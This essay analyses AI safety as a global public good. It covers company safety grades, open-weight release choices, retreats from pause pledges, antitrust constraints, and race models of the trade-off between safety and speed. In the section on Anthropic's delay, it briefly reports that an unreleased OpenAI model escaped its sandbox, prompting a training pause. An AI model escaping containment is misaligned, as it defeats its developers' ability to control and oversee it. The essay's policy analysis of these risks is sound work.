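The broadest recent comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Published safety research counts towards the grade for existential safety, as do support for outside researchers, internal monitoring and the company's strategy for extreme risks.

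| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Existential safety | Frontier Model Forum member (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
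| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose other members are Amazon and Microsoft. Felstead describes its AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research, and its members' agreement to share safety information, about which they have disclosed very little. Both are attempts to provide shared goods. All six members are large American companies, and the four that the reviewers graded have the four highest scores.

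Contributions therefore seem to concentrate in a fairly rich group, but within that group they don't follow wealth. Google and Meta are much larger businesses than Anthropic and OpenAI, but they score lower. xAI is the clearest exception. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the developer of its Grok models SpaceXAI, and SpaceX owns Colossus 2. Yet xAI scored below two Chinese companies, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The standard model allows for this if the richest actor cares less about the shared good than the others do.

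The index measures contributions only loosely, because the reviewers judged each company against a fixed standard rather than by what it gave up. A small developer that spends a tenth of its budget on safety could score below a large one that spends a hundredth, so the grades can't show whether the large members bear a disproportionate burden, as Olson predicted. Counting safety papers wouldn't show this either, since a breakthrough and a minor result would count the same.

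There are also reasons to doubt the ranking. Answering the institute's survey counts in a company's favour, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safeguards. Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. These objections cast more doubt on the exact scores than on the very wide gap between the top three and the bottom three.

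### A laggard that gave something up

Moonshot, which the reviewers did not grade, contributed without being a leader. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it planned to publish the model's *weights*, the files that let anyone run and modify it. To limit misuse, it first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the environments in which the model learns by trial and error, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

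This lowered the share of tasks the model solved on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws to 81 percent, from 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. Attackers' abilities therefore depend on the most dangerous model available to them, which makes protection against them a weakest-link good.

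By that standard, Moonshot gave up more than it needed to. An open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test. If attackers pick the best open model, Moonshot's decision lowered the score available to them from 90.5 to 85.7 percent, and reducing its own model's score further, to 81 percent, made no difference. A farmer in the flood bank example would not have made that extra effort. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

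Moonshot's sacrifice was limited, because attackers still got a far more capable tool than its previous model, which had solved only 33.3 percent of the tasks. The decision also may not have been entirely voluntary. InternetUA, citing Reuters, reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Governments have also restrained leading developers, which the models of voluntary provision don't cover. In June, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release.

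### What does it mean for a developer to leave?

A fisher who takes his boats elsewhere no longer depends on the lagoon, but a global catastrophe would reach AI developers wherever they went. They can leave only the arrangements that are supposed to prevent it, either by dropping a voluntary commitment or by moving to a country with lighter rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". The exit option is worth whatever a developer gains from faster development or lower spending on safety.

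The best-documented case is a set of pledges by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. By mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some had made them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made this change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

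A condition about competitors follows the same logic as the two-season fishery, where even the larger fisher stops waiting if his neighbour can take most of the stock. The retreats don't show that leaders have better exit options, because the companies that retreated were also the four highest scorers, and a company that never promised to pause has no such promise to withdraw.

### Who should pay?

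Blomquist and colleagues discuss a precedent for dividing the cost, though they don't propose a division themselves. The UN climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" gives every country some duty to act, and gives a greater duty to those that contributed most to the problem and can best afford to address it. Developing countries had feared that emissions limits would hold back their industries, and Blomquist and colleagues expect similar fears about AI safety rules. If governments applied the principle to AI, they would presumably require basic safeguards in every country and have the few countries and companies with the most advanced systems pay most of the cost.

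Other proposals involve common funds. Blomquist and colleagues report that prominent AI scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called for funds to support independent research on safety and verification. A UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund to narrow the gap between countries.

The type of public good affects how much financing it needs. AI Impacts use a classification by Scott Barrett, an economist who studies global public goods. Under this classification, countries need to share costs when they provide a best-shot good together, and sometimes when the good depends on the weakest link. When the good consists of everyone refraining from something, countries need enforcement but no financing.

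For a weakest-link good, leaders might pay for laggards' safeguards out of self-interest, as the richest farmer paid for part of the poorest one's flood bank. They could, for example, share computing power for safety work, which Felstead thinks would support smaller developers. But a laggard might instead use the chips to build a stronger model that competes with the leader's. Finished tests and monitoring tools would be harder to divert, so giving those looks safer than giving money or chips.

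Blomquist and colleagues raise several objections to treating AI safety as a global public good. If everyone is responsible for it, the leading developers and governments may feel less responsible. Differentiated duties partly answer this objection by explicitly assigning the largest share to the leaders. A second objection, that companies will do less safety research if others expect them to give it away, is harder to answer. This is ordinary free riding, and a duty to share would make it worse unless somebody also paid for the research. Developing countries might also have to follow costly rules that they had little say in writing.

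### What competitors may lawfully agree on

Leaders that want to share the work also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Under the US Sherman Act, courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including those that fix prices, divide markets or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

Felstead expects most joint testing and sharing of incident reports to be lawful under that weighing. An agreement to pause development is legally much riskier, because a court could treat it as a limit on output. The risk is smaller if each company separately hires the same independent auditor and promises to stop when the auditor finds a danger, though Felstead considers even this only arguably lawful. A company that pauses independently, or because the law requires it, should be legally safe. Developers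 can't legally fund safety by promising not to undercut one another's prices, since that would be price fixing even if they spent all the extra revenue on testing.

Legal uncertainty may discourage even lawful cooperation. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what the industry may do together, and that December the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models the following year, so the uncertainty doesn't prevent all cooperation. The old guidelines wouldn't have helped the leading developers much, even though those developers have the most to contribute, because the safe zone suited smaller ones better. It covered only collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less.

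A 1993 law prevents many joint research projects from being treated as automatically illegal under antitrust law, but it excludes agreements that limit output. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary pauses in response to specific dangers. He also supports a draft exemption for sharing information about the risks of advanced models, similar to one that Congress passed for cybersecurity in 2015. New guidelines would be quicker than new laws, but they wouldn't stop private parties from suing.

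## Does a wider gap between AI developers lead to more safety?

A developer that spends more on safety has less to spend on speed, so a less careful rival may overtake it. A farmer who spends a day on the canal doesn't face this risk, because he ends up with less rice but his neighbours can't take over his farm. Economists and political scientists have modelled the trade-off between safety and speed in AI races. In some models, a wide gap makes the leader more careful, because it can slow down and still win. In others, a wide gap can make the laggard more reckless.

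Neutrality can hold even when developers are rivals. If all safety work were published research that protected everyone equally, a transfer between two contributors would change only how much of the research each paid for. Each would still spend as much on speed as before, so the gap between them would stay the same. Neutrality fails because much safety work protects only the developer's own system. The risk then depends on how careful the winner is, which depends on who is ahead and by how much.

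### A narrow gap and a wide gap

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known race model. Each team $i$ has a capability $c_i$ and chooses a level of safety $S_i$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c_i - S_i$ builds the first powerful AI. This AI works as intended with probability $S_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

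A disaster is worth 0 to everyone and a team's own success is worth 1. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between the teams. At $e=0$ a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $S$, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below $S-\Delta$, for an expected payoff of about $S-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $S(1-e)$. Overtaking is therefore attractive only when $S$ is above $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses

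$$S = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as $e$.

The table shows the risk of disaster for two divisions of the same total capability.

| Enmity | Narrow gap (0.6 and 0.4) | Wide gap (0.8 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.8, the wide gap raises the leader's payoff from 0.25 to 0.75 and the laggard's from 0.05 to 0.15. The laggard would do better to give up the capability, since it is unlikely to gain much from a close race.

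A small transfer shows how neutrality fails. With the narrow gap and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the laggard's is 0.05. If 0.02 units of capability moved from the laggard to the leader and both adjusted their safety one for one, as the canal farmers do, their safety levels would be 0.27 and 0.03. The sum would be the same and neither would gain on the other, but the risk of disaster would fall from 75 to 73 percent because it depends only on the winner's safety. In fact, the leader can raise its safety to 0.30 without tempting the laggard to overtake it, because the transfer widens the gap to 0.24.

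By the same reasoning, gifts to a laggard are dangerous. If the leader gave the laggard 0.1 of its 0.8 in capability, perhaps as chips meant for safety work, the gap would shrink from 0.6 to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.8, the risk would double from 25 to 50 percent.

In this model, only the gap between the top two developers matters, so more inequality doesn't always increase safety. Suppose three developers have capabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Moving 0.1 from the weakest to the second makes capability more unequal overall, but it narrows the gap at the top from 0.4 to 0.3. At an enmity of 0.8, the risk rises from 50 to 62.5 percent.

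### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when each team's capability is random. If the capabilities of $n$ teams are drawn uniformly from between 0 and $\mu$, the average gap between the top two is $\mu/(n+1)$. With $\mu = 1$, the average gap is a third for two teams and a sixth for five, so the leader has less room for caution, on average, when there are more teams.

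A high $\mu$ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when $\mu$ is 1 and the enmity is 0.5:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their positions, because they can't tell when they need to cut corners. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or every team's depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a larger field is then likely to be very capable, and very capable teams take few risks. At $\mu = 4$, for example, going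 from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

AI developers publish scores on shared tests, so they probably know a good deal about each other's capabilities. It isn't clear that this is bad. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a slower pace.

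### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the laggard never overtakes, because the leader cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead. Luck plays a larger part in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), which models two states learning about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. An attempt to use the technology may win the race, cause a disaster that hurts both states, or achieve nothing. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can use the technology without risk, so each has some reason to wait.

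Winning is worth 0, losing is worth $-e$ and a disaster is worth $-1$. A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows when it will gamble. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it acts now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Its expected payoff from acting is $-0.1 - 0.6e$, which is better than $-e$ when

$$0.4\,e > 0.1,$$

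or when the enmity is above 0.25. If the laggard is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 5 percent, it gambles only when the enmity is above about 0.67.

A laggard that catches up has less reason to take this gamble. It can use an equally powerful system with less risk because it understands the system better, and it has a fair chance of reaching the safe level first. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a tie can be safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard waits, and a gap is safer than a tie.

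Between bitter rivals, then, a moderate gap can be the most dangerous, much as moderate inequality was the most harmful in the two-season fishery. Widening the gap would help if the laggard then gave up, but closing it would help too. A leader facing a desperate laggard may also become more reckless, because it wants to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

The two models differ mainly in whether a weaker system can win the race. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, so a leader with a large enough lead can be completely safe and still win. In the later model, a weaker system can win, which may be realistic for a cyberweapon that needs to work only once, but less so for a commercial product that customers compare with its rivals.

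Sharing safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, one state starts ahead of the other and the enmity between them is 0.3. If the most powerful AI system available to a state has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, both states use theirs at every stage. Above 17 percent, they can settle on an outcome in which the laggard waits, and above about 20 percent, the leader can wait too. Research that reduced this chance from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would use their most powerful systems instead of waiting. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who may use those systems anyway, in which case making them safer reduces the risk.

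### Who should get cheaper computing power?

The gap is fixed at the start in Armstrong and colleagues' model and changes by chance in Stafford and colleagues'. Jensen and colleagues let developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If developer $i$ uses $X_{p,i}$ units for performance and $X_{s,i}$ for safety, then

$$p_i = B_i X_{p,i}^{\beta}, \qquad O_i = A_i X_{s,i}^{\alpha}\, p_i^{-\theta}.$$

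Here $p_i$ is developer $i$'s performance, and $O_i$ is its odds of not causing a disaster, so odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance of safety. $\theta$ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half, so doubling performance takes four times the computing power. If $\theta$ is 1.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety, its odds of being safe fall by 16 percent, which turns a 90 percent chance of safety into 88 percent. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the chance from 90 to 91 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, cheaper computing power makes the world less safe when $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$,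 which is 1 in this example.

A small subsidy for one developer often reduces safety unless $\theta$ is low, but a large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants. The other developers can then hardly compete, so the subsidised developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety. This is the clearest case for a very wide gap, but it depends on the prize being fixed. If a more powerful system is worth more even to a developer without rivals, the leader has a reason to keep improving performance, and the result no longer strictly holds.

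For subsidies of moderate size, the best recipient depends on $\theta$. Jensen and colleagues compared subsidies that halve the price of computing power, in a case where one developer is better at turning it into performance. If safety is much harder to achieve in powerful systems, helping the better developer is safer than helping its rival, because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. If $\theta$ is very high, it's best to subsidise nobody. If $\theta$ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is better than helping the stronger one, since a wider gap would push the weaker one to cut corners.

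Giving the subsidy to the developer that cares more about safety can reduce safety. Suppose the developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Helping the one that thinks it is harder is safer when their beliefs differ greatly, but not always when they differ a little. If they instead disagree about how bad a disaster would be, it is often safer to help the less worried one. That developer responds more strongly to competition, so an advantage makes it more careful, while its more worried rival won't reduce its own safety efforts as much to keep up.

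Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the model exactly, so they computed equilibria for many combinations of parameters. They describe their claims as robust observations rather than mathematical results.

### Fewer firms or richer firms?

A government could also change how many developers there are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed but split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

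Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical number. Below that number, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, while above it, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on both speed and safety.

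A firm may race to build AGI even if it expects to lose by doing so, because it would expect to lose more if a rival built it. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of being catastrophic, in which case every firm loses 100, and is worth 50 to the winner if it goes well. The expected value of winning is $0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 100 = -10$. If rivals are going to build AGI anyway, the expected value of staying out is $-0.4 \times 100 = -40$, so the firm would rather win.

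These results compare industries that differ in the number of firms and in how much each firm has to spend. They don't show whether two unequal firms are safer than two equal ones. A merger may reduce risk by removing a competitor, even if it doesn't increase the leader's advantage.

In an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), players can value winning differently. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. This resembles a weakest-link good, where one developer can undo the caution of the others. But additional players reduce recklessness in this model, and the danger comes from having at least two competitors. Whether more competitors make a race riskier therefore depends on the details of the race.

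### Would the leader agree to stop?

If developers could agree to stop, the leader could be careful without a large lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of catastrophe doesn't deter racing, because it affects every player's payoff equally and so cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay with a simple model of two players, takes the opposite view by allowing for an outcome in which neither side builds the system. Winning is worth $W$, losing costs $W$, and losing control of the AI costs both sides $D$. If the chance of losing control is $q$, building alone is worse than having nobody build when

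$$q > \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If $D$ is nine times $W$, the cutoff is 10 percent. Above the cutoff, each side prefers to stop if the other does, so an agreement mainly has to assure each side that the other is complying. Below it, each side would be tempted to cheat.

Inequality doesn't change this cutoff, but according to the essay it can change whether the leader wants an agreement. If $D$ is still nine times $W$ and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, it prefers a race to a joint halt whenever the risk of losing control is below about 6 percent, whereas two equal rivals would both prefer the halt at any positive risk. A lead may therefore let a developer be more careful during a race but give it less reason to end the race.

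The leader could instead offer the laggard something in exchange for leaving the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. They argue that cash works badly without an authority to enforce the deal. A laggard that receives a lump sum can keep racing, and a leader that pays in instalments can stop paying once it is too far ahead to fear the laggard. If the leader shares technology, the laggard stays capable enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

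They find that when the stakes are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. This differs from the usual argument for a large lead, because the agreement depends partly on the laggard's ability to catch up.

### What a large lead may cost

The models that favour a wide gap start with the leader already ahead. A developer or country that tries to create such a gap may have to race for it, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes its opponents more likely to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Stafford and colleagues found this combination of high enmity and a capable laggard to be the most dangerous.

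A large lead could also concentrate power. RAND contrasts the view that rivals will invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI erodes, as with earlier technologies, with the view that AGI could let the leader stay ahead permanently. The possibility of a permanent lead makes losing much worse, so it should increase enmity in the models and make laggards more willing to take risks. The race models' definition of safety also leaves out the danger of concentrated power. Armstrong and colleagues count any AI that works as its developer intended as a success, even if the developer uses it to dominate everyone else.

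A wide gap is most likely to reduce the risk of accidents when the laggard has almost no chance of winning and doesn't see the leader's victory as a disaster. If the laggard does see it as a disaster, reducing enmity is the safer policy. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues, lower enmity never increases the risk, however wide the gap.

### Anthropic's delay and its rivals

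In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.) The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that make its models more capable, some of them to alignment work.

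In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead and about a sixth of a nine-month lead.

Anthropic therefore slowed down without the large lead that the simplest race model requires. OpenAI had done the same earlier. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Amodei said that Anthropic's delay, by contrast, was not a response to an incident. Both cases suggest that concern about safety, or about what an accident would do to the company itself,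 can matter as much as the size of a lead.

The delay probably gives the rest of the world much less than six extra weeks to prepare, because rivals that are only a few months behind can keep developing their AI. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from what Anthropic does with the time, such as improving its security.

A single developer's delay could do more if it persuaded others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. In the canal village, by contrast, each farmer gives less when a neighbour gives more. Armstrong and colleagues' model also differs, because a leader that takes more care than its lead allows gets overtaken.

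OpenAI's public response has been supportive. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that shifting the company's focus to safety would require a sacrifice but be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). He also said OpenAI would match a commitment by Anthropic on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). After the November announcement, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Supporting guardrails is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a training run, so this is only weak evidence that Anthropic's caution is spreading. OpenAI's August pause came before Anthropic's delay and can't have been a response to it.

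Amodei has also asked for a US antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate. The November essay proposes legislation as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists a speed limit on self-improving AI among its principles. Bueno de Mesquita points out that such requests needn't be purely public-spirited, because a rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

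A rule that covered only American developers would preserve the gaps between them, so none would lose its place to another. But it would shorten their lead over Chinese developers. If that lead is nine months, a joint six-week pause would leave about seven and a half months, and six such pauses would use up the lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.
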